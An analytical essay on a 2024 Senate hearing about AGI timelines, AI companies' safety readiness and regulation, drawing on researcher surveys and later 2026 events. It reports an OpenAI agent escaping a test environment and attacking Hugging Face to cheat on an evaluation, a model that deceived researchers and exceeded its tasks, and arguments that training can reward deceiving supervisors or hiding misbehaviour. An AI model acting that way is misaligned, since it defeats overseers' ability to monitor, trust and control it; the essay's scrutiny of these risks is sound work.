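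A system that succeeds half the time at two-day tasks is a useful assistant, while one that manages month-long tasks might replace a good part of somebody's job. Toner's description of steady progress fits both, so her evidence made it reasonable to take AGI seriously but didn't show whether to expect it in three years or fifteen.

### What insiders and outsiders expected

Toner's most direct evidence was what people in the AI companies believed. By September 2024, several of them had publicly given short timelines. In August 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said on a podcast that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated human in an hour-long conversation. That October, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published an essay arguing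 that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible.

These statements support what Toner told the senators, and not all of them come from OpenAI. But they forecast different things. A model that seems well educated in an hour's conversation could be far from able to do most jobs, so Amodei's forecast is easier to satisfy than one for AGI in OpenAI's sense. Prominent people's views are also a poor guide to what their staff believe. Toner said companies are under pressure to raise money from investors and to look like the most exciting place to work, which gives chief executives reasons to sound confident. She quoted Amodei, Altman and others by name in a footnote, but about how badly AI might go rather than when AGI might arrive.

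Her longer range, 10 or 20 years, was close to what some academics were saying. Another of her footnotes quotes Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that people must take seriously the possibility of highly powerful general systems "within this decade or the next", or by about 2040.

The best evidence of what the wider field thought comes from three surveys of AI researchers, which used almost the same questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results of the first, which 352 researchers answered in 2016. The table gives the combined forecasts from all three, with the 2016 answers converted from years ahead into dates.

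| Survey year | Machines better at every task, 10% chance | Machines better at every task, 50% chance | All occupations fully automatable, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2023 survey was the latest of these before the hearing. On the question about tasks, its forecast reached a 10% chance in 2027, the year Saunders's three years end. The survey's definition was stricter than OpenAI's, since it required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Any system that met it would also outperform people at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's definition requires. So a researcher who gave such a system a 10% chance by 2027 should have given AGI in OpenAI's sense at least that much.

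Saunders's forecast looks ordinary next to the survey results. He told the senators that AGI within three years was plausible, and the average published researcher had already put the chance of something harder at about 10%. His own 10% figure was for dangerous AI, which is a different claim, but it would not have shocked the respondents either.

The question about occupations drew a later 10% date, ten years after the end of Saunders's three-year period. Grace and her colleagues could not explain why two such similar questions drew such different answers. They suggested that respondents may have considered physical work only when asked about whole occupations, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines rather than when the machines would exist. Answering questions about particular jobs first, such as surgeon and truck driver, may also have made respondents more cautious.

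Even the way the team asked for a date made a large difference. Half the respondents named the year by which they thought the chance would reach 50%, and the other half gave the chance for particular years. On the question about tasks, the first group's median was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so the team gave them equal weight.

The average also doesn't show how much researchers disagreed. The survey team averaged each person's forecast, so a 10% chance by 2027 could mean that nearly everyone thought it unlikely but possible, or that one researcher in ten was certain and the rest ruled it out. The actual answers fell between these extremes and varied widely. Like the "some" insiders Toner described, some university researchers may therefore have expected AGI in one to three years. The two groups also overlap, because many company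 researchers publish at the conferences from which the survey drew its sample.

Forecasts across the field were also moving towards those of the insiders. The median answer to the question about tasks moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. By the time of the hearing, the 2023 answers were about a year old and predated o1. This shift doesn't make the insiders right. Grace and her colleagues warned that AI researchers are experts in AI research rather than in forecasting, which applies just as much to researchers at OpenAI.

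### How much was not already public?

Very little of the evidence about timing required inside knowledge. Apart from the mistake about the medal, what Saunders said about o1's abilities matched the announcement and the system card, which anyone could read. The spending, the progress of the past decade and the surveys were public too.

The remaining evidence is the two witnesses' reports of what colleagues said to one another. These reports were useful to a senator who suspected that talk of AGI was only marketing, because a company has less reason to have its engineers pretend to one another in private than to promote its products to customers. Saunders had also resigned partly because he took the possibility of AGI seriously, which is good evidence that he was sincere.

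Sincere people can still be wrong, and this group was not a random sample. People who think AGI is decades away are less likely to join a company whose stated purpose is to build it, and those who think it is close have more reason to resign over safety and testify to the Senate. Inside knowledge therefore gave the senators clearer evidence that some well-placed people expected AGI soon, but almost no new reason to think those people were right.

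Better evidence may have existed in the non-public information that worried the signers of the June open letter. That information could include unreleased models' test scores, or internal estimates of how much the next round of training would improve them, and it might have made three years look more or less likely. Toner was bound by confidentiality obligations from her time on the board, and neither she nor Saunders gave the senators any such figures.

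## Why did the former Google and Meta witnesses not give a date?

Mitchell and Harris answered Blumenthal's closing question about when AI would be as smart as people, but neither named a year. Mitchell said she did not know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence. Harris said the date might not matter to the senators, because people with very different worries about AI wanted the same rules. He added that AGI was not his field. Neither said that AGI was far away, so their answers are not evidence against Saunders's estimate of three years.

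### Mitchell's objection to the question

According to Hendrix's transcript, Mitchell could make sense of the related idea of a system that does well on many different tasks that matter to people. She said it was a mistake to group those tasks together and call the result basically human. She thought the pursuit of AGI might be "inherently problematic" when nobody says which tasks the systems should solve.

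Mitchell had made a similar argument in her written statement, which the Senate Judiciary Committee posted online. In an appendix on common misunderstandings, she called "general purpose" a myth, or "a way of not being clear". Developers of older AI systems chose a task, such as finding tumours in scans, and collected data for it. Developers of large language models collect as much text as they can, and that text happens to include examples of translation, summary, programming and other tasks. The model learns these tasks as a side effect, and nobody lists them. Mitchell argued that a company that calls its model general is therefore only declining to say what the tasks are, and has not shown that the model works for everything.

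A test score means little unless you know what task the system is for. Mitchell gave the example of cancer detection, where finding every real cancer may matter more than avoiding false alarms. A developer who knows this can choose the right measure and check whether the system works as well for women as for men. She also recommended that developers chart who will use a system, who else it will affect, and in what circumstances, including unintended ones. This chart would be very hard to fill in for a system whose uses nobody has stated.

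She proposed instead building models for stated tasks and training them on data chosen for those tasks. She told Blumenthal that developers would then have more control and could study more rigorously how a model's inputs affect its outputs.

The results for o1 support her complaint about the label. The model improved greatly at programming contests but showed no clear advance in autonomy. Calling it "closer to AGI" would have hidden that difference. The case for task-built models is weaker. At the informatics olympiad, OpenAI's general-purpose models of 2025 did far better than its specially trained version of o1 had the year before, though Nvidia's purpose-built system did better still in 2026. A general model can also do jobs its developers never thought of, which is a large part of its commercial appeal.

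Mitchell also hoped that a better science of training data would make AI's behaviour predictable. She wanted researchers to test which kinds of data lead to which kinds of behaviour, and to repeat the tests as they made a model larger. She wrote that this would help with both discrimination and existential harms, such as a model that activates weapons and gives deceptive explanations. She thought such behaviour was most likely when the training data contained something similar, so she considered the solutions to current harms and long-term risks "largely the same".

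She acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether models can do things unlike anything in their training data. Saunders told the senators that human supervisors reward a system when it appears to be doing the right thing, and that more capable systems could find new ways to manipulate those supervisors. A model might therefore learn to deceive because deception earned rewards, even if its developers had removed every example of deception from its training text. Her approach of choosing the data carefully would still help, but probably wouldn't be enough.

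### AGI as a goal for research

Mitchell developed her objection with 15 co-authors in a position paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025). They describe six "traps" that keep researchers from choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

The trap closest to her testimony is "Generality Debt", which means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The name comes from "technical debt", the extra work that programmers create for themselves later by taking shortcuts. The paper lists eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a model can do, the variety of data it can handle, and whether it was tested on data used in its training. A model can improve in one of these ways and not in the others.

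Another trap is the "Illusion of Consensus", in which people use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal. OpenAI, for example, publicly defines AGI in terms of outperforming humans at work, but the paper cites reports that its agreement with Microsoft counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could reach that figure with systems that do far less than most jobs, or build systems that do most jobs and lose the profits to cheaper competitors. Anyone forecasting when OpenAI will reach AGI therefore has to say which test they mean.

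The other four traps concern how researchers work and who chooses their goals. Vague concepts make claims hard to refute, and supposedly technical definitions can hide political or ethical choices. Money and luck may decide which goals researchers adopt. Researchers also leave out other disciplines and many of the communities that AI affects.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers set specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and include more people in choosing them. If the field wants a single overarching goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is an attractive aim but no easier to define than AGI.

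They also consider the objection that AGI only needs a better definition. They concede that someone might keep AGI as a goal and avoid the traps, but they reply that people usually want AGI to be one unifying vision for the field, which conflicts with pursuing many specific goals. They also think the words "general" and "intelligence" encourage hype however carefully researchers use them. These are good reasons to keep the term out of a research agenda, but they don't show that every forecast of AGI is meaningless. A forecaster can specify a list of tasks, a standard of performance and a date, and others can check the result.

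Mitchell was blunter in a 2025 interview with the Financial Times. According to Slashdot's *AI Ethics Pioneer Calls Artificial General Intelligence 'Just Vibes and Snake Oil'*, she said vibes and snake oil "can get you so far" because the placebo effect works relatively well. She also objects to something close to the "highly autonomous" part of OpenAI's definition. That year she and three colleagues at Hugging Face released "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed", which she discusses in All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*. If she is right about autonomy, companies should not build some versions of AGI even if they agree on a definition.

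Emily Bender, who wrote an earlier paper with Mitchell on the dangers of large language models, goes further, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies.

Others have kept trying to define AGI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* presents a new definition, and in The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026) the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" for whether anyone has built it. Related terms are just as unsettled. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Altman said in July 2026 the world was now in the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses humans. Days earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at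 Info-Tech Research Group, said this was not the singularity, because the AI had not set its own goals or become able to sustain itself. Jackson did not dispute what the agent had done, and a lawmaker would learn more from those facts than from how either man used the word.

### Does policy need a definition?

Toner had already answered part of Mitchell's objection in her written statement. She thought lawmakers could act without a perfect definition, because companies were building machines to do a growing share of human tasks.

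Toner and Mitchell were both more comfortable talking about tasks than about human-level intelligence. They disagreed about whether a long and growing list of tasks is a sensible goal, but Toner's argument doesn't depend on the answer, because lawmakers have to deal with what companies are building even if researchers think the companies should be building something else.

But "a growing share of tasks" needs a definition too. The share depends on which tasks are on the list and whether a task that takes ten minutes counts as much as one that takes a month. Lawmakers can decide whether to act before settling this, but they have to settle it when drafting a law. For example, Toner wanted disclosure rules for "high-stakes AI systems", and a company would need to know whether its model was one. Mitchell's suggestion to start with the people affected can help here. She listed children, weapons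 and violence, intimate images made without consent, and systems that can act in the real world as areas for legislation, and a law could cover all of these without using the term AGI.

### Do people with different fears want the same rules?

Harris based his answer on a couple of conferences to which Stuart Russell, a colleague at Berkeley, had invited him. He met hundreds of people there who had devoted their careers to stopping AI from wiping out humanity, while his own work was on bias, elections and harm to children. He told Blumenthal that they hardly disagreed about policy. They all wanted companies to be liable for harm, to register and to hold licences, and they wanted provenance rules that let people find out whether AI made a piece of content. Blumenthal agreed that the date was not that important.

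Mitchell, like Harris, thought that different risks had largely the same solutions. Her proposals included help for people harmed by AI and labels on AI-generated media. But she put much more weight than Harris did on research into training data, and did not ask for AI companies to be licensed.

Harris was also describing the views of people who attend conferences with him. Some critics of the industry reject the talk of extinction. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru, who once led Google's Ethical AI team with Mitchell, calls claims of existential risk overblown. She accuses technology leaders of promoting self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws, and sees this as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Gebru and Harris both want companies to answer for the harm they cause. But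 a critic who fears regulatory capture could reasonably oppose licensing, because large companies can more easily afford to comply than small ones.

Harris's rules also don't cover everything that worries people about AI today. Labelling deepfakes, for example, does nothing about data centres or AI weapons. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the debate over apocalypse or salvation draws attention away from both.

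People who support the same rule may want different things from it. A regulator concerned about bias would compare a hiring program's decisions across groups before licensing it, while one concerned about catastrophe would test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. When Senator John Kennedy asked what code of behaviour a licence should enforce, Harris said AI systems should not harm people, discriminate or give incorrect advice that hurts someone. Almost anyone could agree to that, but it doesn't settle the tests, the pass marks or the cost.

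Liability also works better for some harms than for others. Toner told Kennedy that it was very unclear how the law should divide responsibility for AI's mistakes, and that clearer rules could give companies better incentives. Senators Durbin and Hawley later introduced a bill to let people sue over harms from AI, as the Center for AI Safety reports. The threat of a lawsuit can make a company more careful about a biased hiring tool, but it is a weaker deterrent against a disaster whose damage the company could never pay for, and after human extinction nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. People who fear extinction may therefore support liability but also want the government to be able to stop a dangerous system before anyone uses it.

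### When the date does matter

Harris's argument is strongest for measures that are cheap and already useful, because lawmakers can justify them without a forecast. Provenance labels can help voters now, whether AGI is three years away or thirty. Legal protection for whistleblowers, better technical expertise in government, and independent audits of companies' claims about their models can also help on either timeline. Toner recommended many such measures because they would help with present problems and prepare the government for more advanced AI.

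The date matters more for measures that are expensive or take a long time. Suppose a company needs two years to make its systems secure enough to resist theft by a foreign government. If dangerous AI is three years away, the company has to start within a year, but if it is twenty years away, it can wait much longer. The work has to be finished before a theft, because better security afterward would not get the system back. Saunders warned the senators that a foreign government might steal an advanced system before anyone understood how dangerous it was, leaving two countries afraid of each other's AI.

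Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is just as hard to undo. Harris said that once a company releases the weights, "you never get them back". He opposed exempting such models from AI laws, while Mitchell preferred to match how open a model is to its foreseeable risks. Both approaches require someone to assess a model before its release, and the time available to develop good tests depends on how soon dangerous models arrive.

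Companies can also lose some of their advantage without losing the weights. In April 2026 Toner told the Senate Judiciary Committee about "distillation attacks" by Chinese AI firms on leading American companies, according to CSET (2026). Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Securing the weights does not prevent this, so companies also need to watch how customers use their models.

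Preparing for automated research is probably the most time-sensitive task. If AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, later advances could come faster than Congress can pass laws. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework was still a draft a year after they released it. Lawmakers would therefore need to decide beforehand what companies must report and who can halt a risky project. It would help to require companies to disclose how they use advanced models internally as well as what they sell, as Toner proposed. Without that rule, a company could automate much of its research before the government knew.

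Lawmakers can rely less on a predicted date if they tie rules to what a model can do. Saunders suggested regular tests for dangerous abilities, with extra requirements only for models that reach a set level. Toner wanted Congress to prepare stronger oversight that it could introduce "perhaps quickly, perhaps slowly". If progress stalled, the stricter requirements would not apply. But this approach requires reliable tests before a dangerous model exists, and Toner described the science of measuring AI as extremely immature.

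## Why did the witnesses say the companies would not be ready?

Toner and Saunders raised the timeline for AGI as part of an argument for regulation. Neither of them set it out formally, but it had four steps:

1. Someone may build AGI soon, perhaps within a few years.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe or keep it under control.
3. The companies will not be ready in time, because competition rewards speed over preparation.
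4. The government therefore has to set rules for them.

The first step makes the second urgent. If AGI were fifty years away, a company could work slowly on the unsolved research problem in the second step without doing much harm. OpenAI's leaders did not dispute that AGI was coming or that making it safe would be hard. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered criticism from its safety researchers in a statement reposted as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. They wrote that OpenAI had helped the world prepare for AGI by drawing attention to its risks, and that "the future is going to be harder than the past". They and the witnesses disagreed over the third step, which was also where former insiders had the most to add.

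The fourth step follows only if rules would improve on the companies' own judgement. Companies often object that the science of AI safety is too young to support regulation. Toner replied that "science or no science" they kept building more capable systems, which hundreds of millions of people were already using. She was right that the companies can't use their ignorance as a reason to delay rules while they keep building. But the lack of mature science is also a problem for regulators, who would have to decide which tests to require.

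### Security gaps around GPT-4

Saunders's most specific accusation was that, for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, weak security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get past the access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. This was close to an eyewitness account, because he was describing his own workplace and what he could have done there. But he gave no dates or technical details, and he did not allege that anyone had taken a model. A gap open to hundreds of employees also helps outsiders, because a foreign spy would need to recruit or hack only one of them.

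He blamed a company goal called "research velocity". He told Blumenthal that OpenAI was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they made extra work for researchers or slowed them down.

Saunders's former teammate Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a similar complaint, saying OpenAI's security was too weak to protect key secrets if foreign agents got inside, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). A spokesperson said OpenAI appreciated his concerns and that they were not the reason he left. His account supports Saunders's, although the two are not fully independent witnesses because they worked on the same team. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly answered the specific claim about GPT-4.

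By August 2026, OpenAI was accepting the kind of delay that Saunders said it used to avoid. It told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and that it would pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI took a week to find out that one of its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, according to Fortune (2026). It then stopped training new models for two weeks while it added more monitoring of its agents and isolated its test environments better. In a letter of 2 September, Representative Casar's office (2026) told Altman that OpenAI's own answers revealed "significant security errors", including improper sandboxing (failing to seal a system off while testing it). The office also complained that OpenAI had not released the logs.

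The incident makes Saunders's broader complaint more believable, because a company that had put security first would probably have noticed within a week that its own agent had attacked another firm. It doesn't prove that anyone could have stolen GPT-4, since an AI agent escaping is a different failure from an employee taking a model.

### Why human approval may not be enough

For the second step of the argument, Saunders said that training by human approval can reward a model for deceiving its supervisors. He added that a system might hide misbehaviour until deployment, and that companies would need new methods to deal with both problems. He was giving an expert's opinion of a widely used training method, and did not claim to have seen a model behave in either way.

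Training could come to favour deception even if the model starts with no intention to deceive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's honest attempts at a task win approval 60% of the time, and that faked answers win approval unless supervisors spot them. If supervisors spot half the fakes, faking succeeds 50% of the time and training favours honesty. If the work becomes harder to check and they spot only 30%, faking succeeds 70% of the time and training favours faking.

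Misbehaviour is even harder to correct if a model behaves well whenever people are watching, because its supervisors see nothing to penalise. Toner was also pessimistic, calling current safety methods "bandaids" that were unlikely to hold as the systems got smarter.

One response is to have a computer grade the answers, which works well for programming problems. But a model can learn to fool a program, just as it can learn to fool a person. For example, the agent that attacked Hugging Face was trying to cheat on an evaluation.

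Later evidence supports the warning. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, a model called GPT-6.1 Astra tried to deceive researchers and did things beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI caught this before release, so its tests can detect some deception, but they can't show how much goes undetected.

OpenAI has also changed how it supervises its models. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released before GPT-6.1, OpenAI says it monitors everything its models do in a task, including their "chains of thought", the reasoning they write out as they work. Because a model could do harm inside the company long before its release, it also matters that OpenAI evaluates a model's alignment before staff can use it, and that a poor result can block that use. Saunders had told the senators that every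 AI system was vulnerable to jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists them much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September 2026, citing reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' failures and that its changes had made GPT-6 Astra harder to audit and more prone to deception. Blumenthal's complaint and OpenAI's account could both be accurate, because a company can read all of a model's reasoning and still learn little if the reasoning doesn't reveal what the model is doing.

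### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI had asked the Superalignment team to find better methods. Saunders told the senators that the team no longer existed, and that its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. He had seen the struggle himself until February 2024. Sutskever and Leike left that May, so he must have learned from others that the team had ended.

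At the hearing, Blumenthal read out part of Leike's public farewell. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for some time. He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into security, monitoring and safety for the next generation of models, and worried that it was not on course to solve these problems.

The team's former head and one of its members made much the same complaint. But Saunders did not say how much computing power the team had received, so the senators could not compare it with the 20 percent OpenAI had promised for safety research. In their statement, Altman and Brockman defended the company's overall record, citing its teams' work to release GPT-4 safely and its later improvements in monitoring abuse.

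More testimony came in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Rosie Campbell had worked on a separate OpenAI team that prepared for the risks of AGI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would close both her team and the Superalignment team. That date cannot be right for Superalignment, because Saunders had already described that team as gone in September 2024. Either Campbell or the newspaper probably confused the dates of the two closures.

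Campbell supported him on the main point. She said OpenAI had become more focused on products and less on research during her time there. The company offered members of the teams other jobs, so some of their work may have continued, but Campbell left because she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do.

OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. OpenAI could have had the better approach and still have been unprepared for AGI. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict does not settle whether OpenAI's safety teams had enough resources, because Musk's central claim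 was that the company had abandoned its charitable mission.

OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its new head of preparedness in February 2026. The company declined to comment when TechCrunch asked how it now planned to align AGI, which had once been the Superalignment team's job.

### Microsoft's release of GPT-4 in India

In her written statement, Toner said her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she meant, she first described the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had jointly set up to review models before release. She said Microsoft, while planning a very important launch, had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the safety board's approval.

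Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, but she told the senators only what the press had reported. Others have since confirmed the episode. The Indian news outlet Madhyamam reported that Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in the Indian tests, then admitted it after a New Yorker investigation. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

In a 2023 account of its safety practices, Microsoft wrote that the two companies had set up the joint board's processes in 2021 and used them to review GPT-4. That may well be true, but a review does little to protect users if one of the companies can start releasing the model before the review is finished.

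Microsoft broke the rule, so the episode is better evidence against Microsoft than against OpenAI. OpenAI failed to tell its directors. Altman did not mention the release at a board meeting, and Tasha McCauley, a director, heard about it informally afterwards. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, describes a related incident in which Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

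Hawley next asked Toner about her earlier statement that Altman had given OpenAI's directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Without accurate information, directors can't tell when someone has ignored a safety process, so they can't enforce it.

The India release is the best-confirmed of the failures the two witnesses described, but it is also among the oldest, and OpenAI has changed its procedures since. The OpenAI Files, a 2025 collection of concerns about the company's leadership and governance, adds little independent support because, as Fortune (2025) noted, much of its information had already appeared in the press.

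### Release dates and the GPT-4o launch

Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told Blumenthal that the company often promised customers a release date before deciding how much safety work to do in the time left, and that office politics affected the result. He did not name a product. In her written statement, Toner said that launch dates dictated the safety work at "some companies", and asked the senators to imagine planning rocket launches the same way.

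Toner's example was GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, the day before a Google event that OpenAI knew might upstage it. She said people inside the company had raised concerns that it had not been able to keep all its safety commitments before the launch. She and Saunders had both left by then, and she was relaying press reports. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had finished the safety tests in just one week, which upset some employees. OpenAI replied that it had taken "no shortcuts" and had tested the model extensively, internally and with outsiders.

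These accounts don't necessarily conflict. A company can run every planned test in a hurried week, and its staff can still think that it planned too few tests or that they had no time to act on the results.

Toner made a similar distinction when Hawley read out Altman's 2023 assurance to the subcommittee that OpenAI tested any new system extensively before release and brought in outside experts for reviews and audits. In Hendrix's transcript, Toner accepts that this could be accurate. She was concerned about who decided how much testing was enough, and under what pressures. A safety team might help design a product from the start, or receive it a couple of weeks before launch, and Altman's statement could be true in either case. She added that she was speaking about the industry, not a specific incident at OpenAI.

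Mitchell and Harris explained why safety staff tend to lose such arguments. Safety work succeeds when bad things don't happen, which is hard to demonstrate in a performance review. Harris recalled someone who avoided teams like his at Facebook for that reason. Mitchell said people who focused on safety or ethics were promoted more slowly, so they were less likely to become leaders and change how the company worked. These accounts are anecdotal, but they come from people with experience at other companies and suggest that the problem wasn't limited to OpenAI.

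OpenAI was already changing its safety oversight. In the week of the hearing, it introduced a Safety and Security Committee under Zico Kolter, with broad powers to monitor safety measures as the company develops and releases models. It had also agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to its models before and after release. Toner thought the agreement sounded excellent in principle, but said its success would depend on details such as timing and access.

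In 2026 safety concerns did delay OpenAI's launches. It released GPT-6 Astra some weeks late because of the pause after the Hugging Face attack and the extra safety work that followed. In August it also paused some model work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So competition did not stop OpenAI from slowing down, even when its main rival would not.

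The following month, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

This is the strongest evidence against the claim that launch dates determine everything. For once, OpenAI used a safety standard to decide whether to release a model, as Toner had asked. However, OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether the model met it, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-4o would have passed. This launch was also easier to cancel than most, because OpenAI had released three other models that month.

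### How much safety work is enough?

When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough, Toner said it depended "entirely on how rapidly their research progresses". She had serious concerns if the company's boldest predictions were right.

Her answer implies that safety depends on timing, since the same research programme could finish well before AGI arrives or years too late. Judging whether a company's safety work is adequate therefore requires some forecast of what it will build and when, not just a list of its tests and committees.

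A company that tells investors to expect AGI soon will find it harder to tell Congress that its safety work is on schedule.

"Entirely" is too strong, though, because some of these failures didn't depend on how fast AI was advancing. Microsoft's release of GPT-4 without approval would have broken the rules even if AI research had then stopped for a decade, and the security gaps Saunders described put an existing model at risk. Faster progress does make such failures more dangerous.

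OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Whether or not the model deserves that description, OpenAI can hardly defend its safety work as adequate by saying its boldest predictions were wrong. Toner's serious concerns were about a company in that position.

Saunders told the senators that OpenAI would say it was improving, but that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time. OpenAI did improve, but it made some of the most important changes late. It added extra monitoring only after its agent had attacked another company. With GPT-6.1 Astra, however, it found the problem before the launch.

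## How did the senators and the press receive the forecast?

Blumenthal was the only senator who repeated the forecast, and he treated it as a reason to hurry. None of his colleagues disputed it or asked how the witnesses had arrived at it. They mostly asked about deepfakes, privacy, licensing and OpenAI's conduct. Some reporters led with AGI and others didn't mention it. Saunders's 10% estimate got very little attention.

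### What the senators asked

Blumenthal brought up AGI before any witness had spoken. He spent most of his opening remarks on harms that were already happening, such as foreign interference in elections, fake sexual images of schoolchildren and scams that use cloned voices to rob older people. He said AGI offered "even more frightening prospects for harm". He also said the idea that machines might match people in 10 or 20 years was very far from science fiction, and in Hendrix's transcript he adds that "one to three years has been the latest prediction".

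He had presumably read both ranges in Toner's written statement, but he left out that she had attributed the shorter one only to some insiders. The word "latest" also made 10 or 20 years sound out of date, although Toner had described it as the more common view. He had some reason to think that forecasts were getting shorter, since Altman had told the same subcommittee in May 2023 that AGI "may take a long time, I'm not sure" (*Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*).

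Hawley put all his questions to Toner. He asked about Altman's dealings with the board and his 2023 assurances to the subcommittee, whether OpenAI was doing enough on safety, and why competition with China shouldn't stop Congress from regulating. Toner replied that China regulates its own AI companies quite heavily. She said those companies were scrambling to keep up with American ones in a weak economy, with export controls limiting their access to chips. She added that many American consumers distrusted AI, and that light rules could win some of them over.

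A senator who believed that AGI was three years away might want strict rules, or might want to remove every obstacle so that America built it before China. Nobody at the hearing argued for the second approach.

Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, called himself a "liberal arts lawyer" and asked whether the government could regulate an industry it didn't understand. He pointed out that the government had funded and staffed the Manhattan Project itself. Mitchell thought agencies could hire the right people but would struggle to compete with million-dollar pay packages. She suggested that officials might audit companies from the inside under confidentiality agreements. Durbin's question applies to forecasts too, because a government without its own experts can do little to check an insider's view of how close AGI is.

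John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted short answers about what new rules would do for consumers. When Harris described invisible watermarks, Kennedy asked how they helped consumers, and Harris said they were harder to remove than a visible notice. Kennedy also asked whether any company already properly told people they were dealing with AI, what a licence would achieve, and whether existing liability law was inadequate.

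Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about journalism and elections. She complained that the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, was holding up her two bills on election deepfakes, one to ban fakes that impersonate candidates and one to require labels. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, asked how policymakers could tell whether the US AI Safety Institute's agreements for access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were working. Toner said this would be difficult from outside because she expected much of the testing to happen in private, so Congress would need to keep asking the institute.

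Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, came closest to testing the forecast. She asked Toner how systems that think differ from systems that act, and whether the difference mattered for AGI. Toner said the two subjects were closely related and mentioned an idea from Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, which was to give an AI about $100,000 and see whether it could turn that into $1 million. AI systems in 2024 still lacked this sort of independence, so asking how fast companies were making them more independent might have produced evidence about timing. But Blackburn had run over her time, and she turned to protecting musicians from imitation.

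Blumenthal used his second round to ask about whistleblowers, staff incentives, California's deepfake bills, child sexual abuse images in training data, open models, and whether regulation would hold back innovation. The seven senators asked about 30 questions, not counting requests to clarify an answer. Two were about AGI, one from Blackburn and one from Blumenthal, and only Blumenthal's closing question was about when AI would be as smart as people.

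### Blumenthal's case for acting whatever the date

Blumenthal asked his optional "64 billion question" in the last minutes of the hearing. He said the answer mattered to him because once AI as smart as people existed, companies would put it on the market even if there were no standards for it.

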